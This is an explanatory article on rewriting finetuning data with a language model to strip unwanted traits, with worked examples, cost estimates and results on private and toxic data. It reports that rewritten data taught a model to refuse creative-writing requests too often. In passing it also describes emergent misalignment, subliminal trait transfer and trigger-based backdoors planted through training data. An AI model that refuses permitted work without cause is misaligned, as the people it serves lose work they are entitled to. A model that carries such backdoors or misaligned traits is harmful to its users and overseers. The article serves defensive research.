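# Rewriting finetuning data with a language model to remove unwanted traits, and what this cannot control

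## Why finetuning data carries unwanted traits, and what rewriting is meant to do

Supervised finetuning trains a language model further on pairs of prompts and responses, so that the model imitates the responses. Developers use it to make a general-purpose model follow instructions or write code in a particular style, for example. The model usually learns more from the responses than anyone intended. Code samples collected for their clear comments may have security holes, and transcripts of helpful support staff may be full of flattery. A model finetuned on such data picks up an unwanted trait. A trait is a tendency that appears across many prompts, such as answering in Spanish, flattering users or giving harmful advice.

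One remedy is to edit the data before finetuning. A second language model, the rewriter, rewrites each response to remove the unwanted trait while otherwise staying close to the original, and the finetuning then uses the new responses. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) named the general method generative data refinement (GDR) and applied it to private information and toxic text.

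### What the training loss rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Finetuning takes a prompt $x$ and its response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

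The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token actually in the response, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The loss depends only on these probabilities and falls as they rise. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training toward a target that puts probability one on the observed token and zero on every alternative. This treats all tokens in the response as equally reliable, whether they open a security hole or belong to a helpful comment.

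The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for token $k$ is $p_k - Q_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's current probability for that token and $Q_k$ is the target. The target is 1 for the token in the response, so training raises that token's score in proportion to $1 - p_k$. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and one with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95. Most of the push therefore goes to whatever in the responses differs from what the model would have written anyway. If every response opens by praising the user's question, and the model would not have done so, training pushes the model toward that praise.

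Several variants of finetuning try to fix this by changing the loss so that it pushes less on improbable tokens. Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability may mean that the token is a poor one to imitate, or that the model lacks the knowledge that finetuning is meant to teach. The probability alone cannot distinguish these cases, so information about what is wanted has to come from somewhere else. They propose using a second model's probabilities during training. They also note that changing the dataset alters the target indirectly. Rewriting does this by replacing the tokens that the loss rewards, without changing the loss itself.

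The loss covers only the training prompts, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises. Habits that run through a whole dataset tend to appear in its other responses too. For instance, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a model finetuned on maths answers in capitalised Spanish also used Spanish and capital letters in general chat.

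### Teachers, students and three ways for data to mislead

The responses in a finetuning set often come from another model. Jiang and colleagues call the model that writes the training data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. For example, a large teacher might write worked solutions to maths problems for a small student to train on. A judge model is a language model that scores training data or a finetuned model's answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) asked each finetuned model eight open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. They used a similar judge to discard incoherent answers. The misaligned-answer rate is the share of the remaining answers that the judge rates as misaligned, and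 much of the evidence on this subject relies on it. Betley and colleagues concede that a model's judgement may miss some aspects of misaligned behaviour, and that the questions may not predict practical harm.

They used this measure to study emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour in a model finetuned only on a narrow kind of data. After being finetuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, GPT-4o generated statements that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

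In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from text that has no visible connection to the trait. The standard example comes from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026). A teacher prompted to prefer owls writes only sequences of numbers, and a student finetuned on those numbers starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

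A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Tan and colleagues built one by finetuning a model on equal amounts of insecure and secure code. Every insecure example had an odd marker in the user's message, and no secure example did. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and behaved normally otherwise.

These phenomena pose quite different problems for anyone hoping to clean data by editing it. A competent programmer can find the flaw in insecure code. The backdoor's marker is visible, but a reader who sees one example has little reason to think it matters. A human reader can't find any sign of the trait in the owl numbers.

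### When deletion works and when it empties the dataset

The obvious way to deal with a bad training example is to delete it, which researchers call filtering. Whether filtering makes sense depends on how the unwanted trait and the wanted skill are distributed across the examples.

Sometimes the wanted and unwanted traits are in different examples. Tan and colleagues finetuned a model on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered general chat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. A developer who wanted only French could delete the Spanish answers and keep half the data, without changing what a model would learn from each remaining example. This requires a detector for the unwanted examples and a dataset large enough to spare them, and both are often available.

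In other data, the unwanted trait and the wanted skill appear in the same response. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, give the example of a code sample that is well documented but contains a vulnerability. Deleting the sample removes both the vulnerability and the good documentation. When most of the dataset is like this, deletion leaves few examples to learn from. To test the effect, they built six datasets in which 95% of the examples had both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, such as technical terminology and harmful financial advice, and 5% had only the wanted one. Models finetuned on the clean 5% alone learned substantially less of the wanted behaviour than models finetuned with a method that kept all the examples. Repeating the clean examples until the amount of training matched recovered some of the wanted behaviour, but it also degraded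 the answers, and in some of the six setups many failed a basic validity check. The experimenters chose the 5% figure, and a real dataset could have a larger or smaller share of clean examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses a dataset of bad career advice in which WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, flags every training example. Deleting all flagged examples would leave nothing, so the paper's experiments rank the examples by their influence on the finetuned model and delete only a fraction.

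Rewriting is attractive mainly because it can remove an unwanted trait from an example without losing the rest. For instance, it can repair the vulnerability in a code sample and keep the comments. It can also help when the unwanted trait appears in separate examples. Translating a Spanish answer into French, for example, adds a French example to the data, whereas deleting the answer would lose one.

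Developers have other remedies besides deleting and rewriting. They can add clean data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) mixes harmless examples from an outside dataset into the harmful ones, in proportions from 1% to 50%, and reports that the harmless examples tended to make incoherent answers more common. Developers can also change the training prompt. Inoculation prompting leaves the responses as they are and adds a request for the unwanted trait, which is dropped when the model goes into use. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), developers of frontier models already use this method, and it adds no training examples, whereas mixing in clean data up to a third of the total makes the dataset 50% larger. Developers can also intervene on the model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes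 while processing text, for example by suppressing during finetuning a pattern associated with misaligned answers. Or they can repair the model afterward with a second round of training. Of all these remedies, only rewriting changes what an existing response says. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) distinguishes its method from inoculation prompting for this reason, since inoculation keeps the harmful responses in the training data.

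### How rewriting came to be used on training data

The technique began with a different purpose, in a line of language-processing research called text style transfer, which tries to change a text's style while keeping the content unrelated to that style. In detoxification, the style to be removed is abuse. An early system from 2018 often replaced offensive words with stock substitutes, such as "big" for an obscene intensifier, and the results read badly.

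By 2021 researchers were building on large pretrained models. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, wanted a tool that would suggest politer wording to people about to post a comment on a news site. They had no pairs of rude and polite versions to train on, only a set of toxic sentences and a much larger set of civil ones. So they trained the model to restore sentences in which some tokens were masked, given the label "toxic" or "civil", and to recover an original sentence from its own rewrite in the opposite style. The second task discourages the model from dropping content, because it needs that content to recover the original. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, tried a paraphrasing model steered by small models of toxic and polite style, and a model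 that replaces toxic words one at a time with inoffensive synonyms.

Keeping the meaning was already the hard part. In one example from Laugier and colleagues, a sentence calling George W. Bush a moron was rewritten as a statement that he was a Republican, which is civil and fluent but a different claim. People did not always do better. A crowdworker asked to soften a sarcastic remark about an incompetent elected "buffoon" wrote "you could find out more about it", which keeps none of the original meaning. Three years later, *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) still described style-transfer methods as generally accurate at removing toxicity but poor at preserving the rest of the meaning. This is tolerable in a comment box, where the commenter can reject the suggestion, but a rewriter working through a training set has no commenter to check with.

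*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, extended rewriting to training data. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and asked it to criticise each answer and rewrite it without any harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal content. In their illustration, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy and writes a revision that advises against it and mentions the legal risk. They paired the original prompt with the revised answer to make a new training example. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time with an instruction drawn at random from a set of 16, which produced about 730,000 revised answers. They finetuned a pretrained model on these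 together with ordinary helpful answers.

The wifi revision keeps the prompt but almost nothing of the first answer. A rewrite like this, which replaces wrong or harmful content with a good answer to the same prompt, is a correction, while one that changes the wording but keeps the content is a paraphrase. According to scores from separately trained models, the answers became more harmless and less helpful with each revision. Some of that loss is intended, because advice against breaking into a network is less useful to someone who wants to break in. Bai and colleagues also found that large models did about as well when asked to revise directly, without a critique first.

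*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used paraphrase on a far larger scale, to make pretraining more efficient. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and it uses enormous quantities of web text, much of it badly written. The researchers had a model of 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of the time, restate web passages in the English of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. A small model was enough because the passage supplied the facts and the model had to supply only the style. They kept passages to 300 tokens, since longer ones tended to lose information in the rewriting, and mixed the rewrites half and half with the original text so that the finished model would still cope with typos and clumsy grammar. Pretraining went about three times faster. Others soon tried variations on this method. *RePro* (2025), which also rewrites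 web text, compares its results with a system that polishes text through small editing programs and another that has a model of 70 billion parameters reason about a passage before rewriting it.

Most of the parts already existed when Jiang and colleagues introduced generative data refinement in September 2025. They brought these parts under one definition, in which a generative model rewrites every item of a dataset so that it meets a stated criterion and otherwise changes as little as possible. The criterion can be anything checkable, from the absence of phone numbers to correct spelling. Earlier detoxification work had relied on models or classifiers trained specially on toxic text, and Jiang and colleagues showed that a capable general model with a suitable prompt could do the job. They wanted to address a shortage of data. Developers hold back large amounts of text that isn't on the public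 web because it may contain private or offensive material, and rewriting could make it usable. They preferred rewriting to having a model invent text from nothing because invented text tends to repeat the same few kinds of sample, while rewrites of real documents keep the variety of the originals.

Within weeks, in October 2025, Tan and colleagues listed rewriting the responses among the existing solutions to a second problem, how to teach a model one trait in a dataset without the others. They cited Jiang and colleagues for the method.

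## How a rewriting pipeline works, step by step

Jiang and colleagues define generative data refinement as a small optimisation problem. It starts from a dataset $D$ of items $x_i$. A function $h$ takes an item and returns 1 if the item meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A second function, $\Delta(x, y)$, gives the distance between two items. The rewriter $g$ is a generative model together with its prompt. Such a model samples its output, so $g(\cdot \mid x_i)$ stands for all the rewrites of $x_i$ that it might produce, each with its probability. The aim is to find a $g$ whose sampled rewrites $y_i$ satisfy

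$$h(y_i) = 1, \quad \text{with } \Delta(x_i, y_i) \text{ as small as possible.}$$

The rewrites together make up the refined dataset $D'$.

Both conditions are necessary. A rewriter could satisfy $h$ for almost any criterion by turning every item into "Have a nice day", and only $\Delta$ would penalize this. It could also reduce the distance to zero by copying every item, but then it would remove nothing. Copying is correct only for an item that already meets the criterion.

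Jiang and colleagues give no formula for $\Delta$. In their experiments, they express it only through instructions in the prompt, such as an instruction to leave a sentence unchanged if it contains nothing private. In finetuning data, an item is a prompt with its response.

### A dataset with two visible traits

The research that introduced inoculation prompting included a rewriting pipeline that added two traits to maths answers, Spanish and capital letters, instead of removing one. It is a convenient example because both traits are easy to see. The researchers started with the training portion of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. They had GPT-4o translate each solution into Spanish and put it in capitals. A judge model then scored each result for correctness from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 90.

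Suppose a developer has only the finished dataset and wants a model that answers in capitals but in English. Every row is in Spanish, so deleting those rows would leave nothing. The researchers listed rewriting as an existing remedy but did not test it on this dataset, where they compared inoculation with finetuning on the unmodified answers. The example below therefore shows how the procedure would run, but has no measured result.

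In an invented row, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50, and the question is how many are left. The response in the dataset reads "EL PANADERO HACE 6 × 12 = 72 PANECILLOS. VENDE 50, ASÍ QUE QUEDAN 72 − 50 = 22. #### 22". The four hash signs mark the final answer, as they do throughout GSM8K. The developer wants the response to read "THE BAKER MAKES 6 × 12 = 72 ROLLS. HE SELLS 50, SO 72 − 50 = 22 ARE LEFT. #### 22".

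Here $h$ returns 1 if the response contains no Spanish. Choosing $\Delta$ is harder. A distance based on meaning would barely penalize a change from capitals to lower case, even though the developer wants to keep the capitals. Counting changed characters would catch that change, but it would also penalize every translated word. The developer needs a distance that ignores the change of language and penalizes every other change, and the easiest way to specify one is to describe it in plain words.

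### Writing the instructions

The developer first has to define the unwanted trait narrowly. An instruction to "write this answer normally" would apply to both the capitals and the Spanish.

The developer then chooses which rows to rewrite. In this dataset, every row needs rewriting. In a mixed dataset, the developer can run a detector first and send only the flagged rows to the rewriter, or send every row with an instruction to return clean ones untouched. A detector helps keep clean rows from being changed, but any bad row it misses goes into training as it was. Sending every row avoids that problem but risks needless changes to the clean ones. Jiang and colleagues sent every row, and when they did this with computer code, their rewriter sometimes replaced harmless placeholder strings with new ones.

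Some pipelines also choose what to change within a row. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove facts that a model had not learned in pretraining, because finetuning on such facts teaches it to guess. They had a language model split each response into single claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The model to be finetuned then answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got a confirming answer and at most two got a contradicting one. The rewriter then removed the unknown claims and kept everything else, including the structure and style.

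The rewriter needs the question as well as the old response, because a response may not make sense alone. For example, "SU HERMANA" in a Spanish answer can mean his, her or their sister, and the rewriter can tell which only from the question.

The rest of the prompt specifies what the rewrite must keep. For the baker, the full prompt could be: "Translate this answer into English. Keep every letter in capitals. Keep all calculations and the final line. Add nothing. Return only the answer." Real prompts are longer, because each line tends to be there to prevent a mistake that some model has made. In their prompt for removing private strings, Jiang and colleagues list things that look private but are not, such as long scientific measurements, and require each replacement to be the same length as the original. For offensive messages, they have the model write out any true facts in the text before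 rewriting it, and forbid it to add opinions or commentary.

The model does not always follow its instructions. In their prompt for code, Jiang and colleagues told the model several times not to rewrite variable names, but it still replaced a variable called `upass` with `abcdef`, which could break the program. They report that such errors were fairly rare. The model also broke the length rule in one of the rewrites they present as successful, replacing a 40-character access token with a 34-character placeholder. Enforcing that rule would require checking the output.

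### Checking the result

The baker's row needs three checks, one for the trait that should go and two for things that should stay.

| Candidate rewrite | No Spanish | All capitals | Final answer 22 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE BAKER MAKES 6 × 12 = 72 ROLLS. HE SELLS 50, SO 72 − 50 = 22 ARE LEFT. #### 22 | pass | pass | pass | keep |
| The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. He sells 50, so 72 − 50 = 22 are left. #### 22 | pass | fail | pass | retry |
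| THE BAKER MAKES 6 × 12 = 72 ROLLS. #### 72 | pass | pass | fail | retry |
| THE BAKER MAKES 6 × 12 = 72 PANECILLOS. HE SELLS 50, SO 72 − 50 = 22 ARE LEFT. #### 22 | fail | pass | pass | retry, if the check notices |

The lower-case rewrite is the most instructive failure. It meets the stated criterion because no Spanish remains, but it loses the capitals. This mistake is likely because English maths solutions are rarely in capitals, and a model translating one will tend toward its usual style. A developer who tested only for Spanish would find no errors in a dataset made up entirely of these rewrites, but a model finetuned on it would not learn to write in capitals.

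Ordinary code can check the capitals by looking for any lower-case letter. It can usually check the final answer by comparing the text after the hash signs in the old and new responses. But in much of the Spanish-speaking world "1.500" means fifteen hundred, which should be written "1,500" in an English answer. If the rewriter copies "1.500" unchanged, the English answer means one and a half, but a character comparison would accept it and reject the correct "1,500".

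The language check is the weakest of the three. A maths answer contains few words, and a language detector would probably classify the row with "PANECILLOS" as English. A judge model could catch the stray word if its prompt asks it to check for single words, but judge models make mistakes too.

Small error rates add up over a dataset. GSM8K has roughly 7,500 training problems, so if 1% of the rewritten rows still contain Spanish and get past the checks, about 75 bad rows go into finetuning. Because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, a model that fitted this dataset exactly would answer such maths problems in Spanish about one time in a hundred. That hardly matters when the unwanted trait is a language, but it could matter a great deal if the 75 rows shared a trigger that someone had planted.

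Cleaning half of a dataset may bring much less than half the benefit of cleaning all of it. Becker and colleagues finetuned the same model on three versions of their data, in which the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims. They then had each finetuned model write short biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia, which supported 51.8% of the claims from the model trained only on known facts, 39.5% with the half-known version and 39.1% with none. Cleaning half of the claims therefore raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for cleaning all of them. They ran this test on one model and one dataset, and did not test text that was 99% clean.

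### Retrying, dropping and finetuning

A row that fails a check can go back to the rewriter. If 5% of 7,500 rows fail, 375 need another attempt, and a single retry at the same failure rate would leave about 19. In practice more will remain, because a row that failed once is likely to fail again.

Retrying also gives a faulty check more chances to accept a bad rewrite. Suppose the rewriter can't produce a good version of some row, and the check wrongly accepts one bad version in ten. The probability that it accepts a bad version within five attempts is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and so does running a second, different check on rows that needed several.

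The simplest way to handle rows that never pass is to drop them, but this mostly removes the rows that are hard to rewrite, perhaps those with the longest problems. Becker and colleagues instead let their rewriter replace a response with a refusal to answer when removing the unknown claims left too little of it.

Finetuning then proceeds as usual, with the original questions and the new responses. The developer has to test the model on prompts unlike those in the dataset to find out whether the rewriting worked. The inoculation researchers used 100 general chat prompts and had a judge model score each answer once for Spanish and once for capitals. The same test would suit a model finetuned on the rewritten dataset. After successful rewriting, its answers would contain many capitals and almost no Spanish.

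### Translation, paraphrase and correction

Like a translation, the baker's rewrite keeps the facts, the order of the steps and the layout, but changes nearly every word. All the content comes from the old response, so the developer can check the new response against it.

Paraphrasing suits traits of phrasing, such as a sneering tone or a compliment at the start of every answer. It would not help in the baker example, because a Spanish answer reworded in Spanish is still in Spanish.

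Both operations preserve mistakes. If the old response had said that 6 × 12 = 62 and that 12 rolls were left, a good translation would keep both errors in English. A correction would change the answer to 22, but the rewriter would have to solve the problem itself because it could not rely on the old response. The developer would also need to check the final number against an answer key, or with a judge model that can do the arithmetic, because a match with the old answer would now mean the correction had failed.

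Corrections also vary in how much of the original they keep. Fixing the baker's arithmetic changes only a few digits, so $\Delta$ stays small. When a response is entirely harmful, only the question is worth keeping, and an instruction to make the smallest change gives the rewriter very little guidance. The new response then depends mostly on the rewriter's own knowledge and tendencies, or on outside material if the developer supplies it, as in pipelines that retrieve safe examples for the rewriter to follow.

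Becker and colleagues' method removes some of the content and smooths over the gaps without adding new facts, which places it between paraphrase and deletion.

### What rewriting costs

Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset takes at most about a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data. They don't show the calculation, but they cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which contains the numbers for it.

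Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying inputs by weights. Each weight, or parameter, takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations for the forward pass, in which it reads or writes a token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. *CWM* (2025) explains that this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the inputs. Training therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still describes these figures as the usual convention. They leave out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which Kaplan and colleagues consider small unless the text is very long.

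The figure of a third comes from dividing $2N$ by $6N$, which assumes that each token of the dataset goes through the rewriter only once. But a rewriter has to read the old text and then write the new one, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts $2N$ FLOPs for every token that a model reads or writes in use. If the old and new texts are equally long, rewriting takes $4N$ FLOPs for each token that later takes $6N$ to train on, or two-thirds of the compute for the training run. So a third is too low for a worst-case estimate, even when the rewriter is no larger than the model in training.

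For finetuning data the full comparison is

$$\frac{\text{cost of rewriting}}{\text{cost of finetuning}} = \frac{2M\,(I + Q + A + A')}{6N\,E\,(Q + A')}$$

where $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of parameters in the rewriter and the student. The other symbols count tokens: $I$ for the instructions, $Q$ for the question, $A$ for the old response and $A'$ for the new one. $E$ is the number of times that finetuning goes through the dataset. The question appears in the cost of finetuning because the student has to process it too. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) counts question and response together in the same way when it estimates the cost of finetuning on GSM8K.

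Suppose the instructions are 150 tokens long, the question is 50 and each version of the response is 100, and the two models are the same size. The rewriter processes 400 tokens per row, which takes $800N$ FLOPs. Finetuning once on the new row processes 150 tokens and takes $900N$ FLOPs, so rewriting takes 89% as much compute as finetuning. If finetuning goes through the dataset three times, this falls to 30%. If the rewriter is ten times the size of the student, rewriting takes almost nine times as much compute as a single pass of finetuning.

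When items are short, processing the instructions takes up a large share of the compute. Jiang and colleagues' prompt for code is over 400 words long, and they apply it to one line at a time, even when the line is a single bracket. A system that stores its processing of the instructions and reuses it for every row avoids most of this work, and in the maths example it would reduce the 89% to 56%. Retries can also require little extra compute. In the formula from *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), a model that writes several answers to one prompt processes the prompt only once, so a second candidate for the baker's row would add $200N$ to the original $800N$.

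When finetuning takes less compute, rewriting takes more relative to it. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. This skips most of the work of computing derivatives for the weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds of the compute of ordinary finetuning. With LoRA, Jiang and colleagues' ratio of rewriting compute to finetuning compute would rise from a third to about a half.

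Counting operations also understates the time rewriting takes. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle. Sardana and colleagues report that training typically uses 40–60% of a chip's capacity, while generation may use as little as 1%. At 50% for training and 1% for generation, writing one token would occupy the hardware about 17 times as long as training on one. The 1% figure comes from small batches, and a developer who rewrites a whole dataset can use much more of the chip's capacity by processing many rows together.

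These ratios matter most for pretraining data, where a third or two-thirds of a training run is an enormous amount of computation. Jiang and colleagues point out that several training runs can share one refined dataset, and that a small finetuned rewriter can replace a large one. For the maths dataset, the computation is trivial. Finetuning a student of 7 billion parameters once on 7,500 such rows takes about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or a few minutes on one modern chip.

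Checking can take more compute than rewriting. Becker and colleagues' method requires sampling ten answers for every factual claim and judging each one. They describe it as more useful for careful diagnosis than for preparing large datasets.

### The four assumptions

The method works only if the trait can be detected in a single response, because $h$ takes one item at a time. Spanish is easy to detect. Facts that a model doesn't know are harder because nobody can spot them by reading, but Becker and colleagues could still test each response separately by questioning the model. Some traits show up only across many responses. If a thousand travel answers each recommend a decent hotel and all the hotels belong to one chain, no single answer has anything wrong with it for the rewriter to fix.

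Rewriting also assumes that the rewriter adds nothing of its own. The rewriter chooses every English word in the baker's answer, and the student learns the choices that recur across the 7,500 rows. Becker and colleagues list as a limitation that the models that select and rewrite the claims may introduce their own biases, phrasing and style of refusal. Their finetuned model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following. Most of the 30 were requests for creative writing, where a lack of factual knowledge is no reason to refuse. The student apparently learned to refuse too often because the rewriter was allowed to refuse.

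Rewriting also relies on the assumption that a model trained on text without the trait will not have the trait. Jiang and colleagues' definition sets conditions only on the dataset, but the result also depends on the student's existing tendencies and how it generalises. When Becker and colleagues trained a model only on facts that it appeared to know, the model improved, but their checks still failed to support about 15% of its claims on one benchmark and 48% in the biographies.

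Finally, the rewrite has to keep the wanted content. About 87% of all claims remained in Becker and colleagues' rewritten data. Compared with a model finetuned on the original responses, the resulting model made about a quarter fewer supported claims on the first benchmark and about half as many in the biographies, largely because it refused more often. Becker and colleagues measured this loss, so they could weigh it against the gain in accuracy. A developer can likewise protect the capitals in the baker's answer by testing for them, but only because someone thought to list them among the things to keep.

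## Removing private information and toxic language

Jiang and colleagues ran their experiments on private information and toxic text with Google models from 2024, mostly Gemini Pro 1.5, so a current model would probably make fewer of the mistakes described below. Most of their tests score the rewritten text itself, and two also check what a small model learned from being finetuned on it.

### Private strings and harmless numbers

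The main test of accuracy used more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal identifier, such as passport numbers and the driving licence numbers of each Canadian province. For each kind, Jiang and colleagues wrote a generator that produces strings in the right format, including any check digits. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote sentences in which somebody reveals an identifier, and the researchers inserted the generated strings. Half of the sentences also name the type of identifier.

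Most of the identifiers consist only of digits. For these, the researchers also put the same number into a sentence where it means something harmless. For example, 81404096586 appears once as a Croatian personal ID number and once as the number of planets in a galaxy. The rewriter should replace the ID number but keep the number of planets unchanged.

Two measures describe how well it does this:

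$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Here $TP$ counts the private strings that the rewriter replaced, and $FN$ counts those it missed. $FP$ counts false positives, which in this test are harmless numbers that the rewriter replaced.

With one prompt for all 108 kinds of identifier and no worked examples, Gemini Pro 1.5 reached a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.80. A commercial detection service reached a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.52. The service combines specialised detectors, most of which match fixed patterns and look for telltale words. It supports all 108 kinds, so the choice of identifiers did not put it at a disadvantage. The test sentences may have helped Gemini, though, because it wrote them itself, under instructions to make it obvious that the string was private, and real leaks are often less obvious.

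At a precision of 0.80, the rewriter also replaces many harmless numbers. Given 100 private numbers and 100 harmless ones, a rewriter with the reported scores would replace 99 of the private numbers and about 25 of the harmless ones. The commercial service would flag 53 private numbers and 49 harmless ones, which is barely better than guessing. These counts are approximate because the published recall is an average over all kinds of identifier, while the precision covers only numeric ones.

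In ordinary text, harmless numbers far outnumber private ones. If one long number in a hundred were private and the rewriter still altered a quarter of the harmless ones, its precision would be about 4%. The real precision would likely be higher, since few harmless numbers have the exact format of an ID number, but a developer can't determine it from the benchmark.

The harm from a false positive depends on whether the developer deletes the flagged document or rewrites it. Developers typically use the commercial service to decide which documents to delete, so a false positive removes a good document. A rewriter keeps the document but puts a wrong number in it. The developer can count deleted documents, but an altered measurement looks like any other, and the student trains on it.

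### Smaller rewriters

Jiang and colleagues gave the same prompt to four smaller models (8 to 27 billion parameters, for those whose names state a size). These models replaced a similar share of the private strings but altered many more harmless numbers. That makes sense, because a long number is easy to spot, but a model has to understand the sentence to tell whether it is an account number or a count of song streams.

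Worked examples in the prompt helped only if the researchers chose them well. When every example contained a private string, recall kept rising as they added more, but precision began to fall after two examples for Gemini Pro 1.5 and after eight for Flash 8B, a small Gemini model. This is probably because the number was replaced in every example, so the examples fit the rule "replace all long numbers" as well as they fit the intended rule. The fall in precision reversed when half of the examples were harmless sentences returned unchanged.

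Finetuning worked even better. After training on 10,000 sentences, Flash 8B had higher recall and precision than Gemini Pro 1.5. The high precision is a little strange, because every training sentence contained a private string, and the results with worked examples suggest that this should have lowered precision. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They produced the training and test sentences in much the same way, so the small model may have learned to recognize leaks as they appear in this benchmark. If so, it would do less well on real emails or chat logs.

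### What a model learns from cleaned records

Data cleaned of private information is useful only if a model can still learn from it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.0 to invent 10,000 companies, each with a current and an incoming chief executive. They treated the incoming executive as private and everything else as public. They turned the records into questions and answers, then finetuned the same small Gemini model on three versions: the original, one cleaned by the rewriter, and one in which the commercial service had redacted the names it detected. The table shows the share of questions each finetuned model answered correctly.

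| Training data | Public facts | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Rewritten | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Redacted by the service | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The service failed because it treats every person's name as private, including the names of current chief executives. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the rewriter's prompt defined anything about the coming change of leadership as private, and a name detector cannot use such a rule. But language models have a real advantage in being able to follow one, because whether a name is private often depends on what the text reveals about the person.

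The rewriter replaced the incoming executive's name with a made-up one, as its prompt required, so Samuel Chen of Anantara Consulting became Isabella Rodriguez. The finetuned model trained on thousands of these false answers, so it presumably scores zero on private facts because it gives false answers, not because it declines to answer. This is harmless when the companies are fictional, but with real records a made-up name could belong to a real person.

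Accuracy on public facts also fell by about a fifth, from 0.32 to 0.25. Jiang and colleagues call the two scores comparable and do not investigate the gap.

### Private information in code

A larger test used 1.2 million lines of code from 479 open-source repositories, in which human experts had marked every line with private information, such as passwords and access tokens. Both the rewriter and the commercial service found most of the repositories that contained private information. The service also flagged many repositories that the experts considered clean, so a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose a lot of good code. The service did poorly at locating the private lines, whereas the rewriter's results mostly matched the experts' line by line. The rewriter could also use context here. It handled the secret key "Harryisagood$boy", which doesn't look like a random string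 but appears next to a variable name that shows it is a key.

Some of the rewriter's apparent errors were mistakes by the experts. The rewriter replaced a website's verification key and a storage location named after a real-estate business, both of which the experts had overlooked. It left alone "test@example.com", which the experts had marked as private even though it is a standard placeholder. It also missed some strings the experts had marked, mainly hash values, which are long codes that programs compute to identify a file or version.

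The errors that matter most for training change what the code does. Jiang and colleagues point out that static analysis, which checks code without running it, can often catch them. It would catch the change from `upass` to `abcdef`, because the program never defines the new name. In another case, the rewriter changed a logging command so that it always records the text "12345" instead of the actual message. This is valid code, so a static check would probably accept it, and the student would be trained on a program that logs the wrong text.

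### Abusive posts

For toxic text, Jiang and colleagues used posts from /pol/, a politics board on the website 4chan that is notorious for racism and obscenity. They sampled 100,000 discussions, took a message and a reply from each, and had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite the pairs in neutral language. The mean toxicity score, rated from 0 to 1 by the automated service Perspective, fell from 0.19 to 0.13.

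The fall of 0.06 left the rewritten posts about as mild, on average, as chat about hobbies. For comparison, the researchers had Gemini invent 100,000 conversations on subjects such as geocaching and antique mirrors, and these scored 0.14. But an average can hide the worst cases. If one message in a thousand were still vile, the average would barely change, and 200 such messages would go into training.

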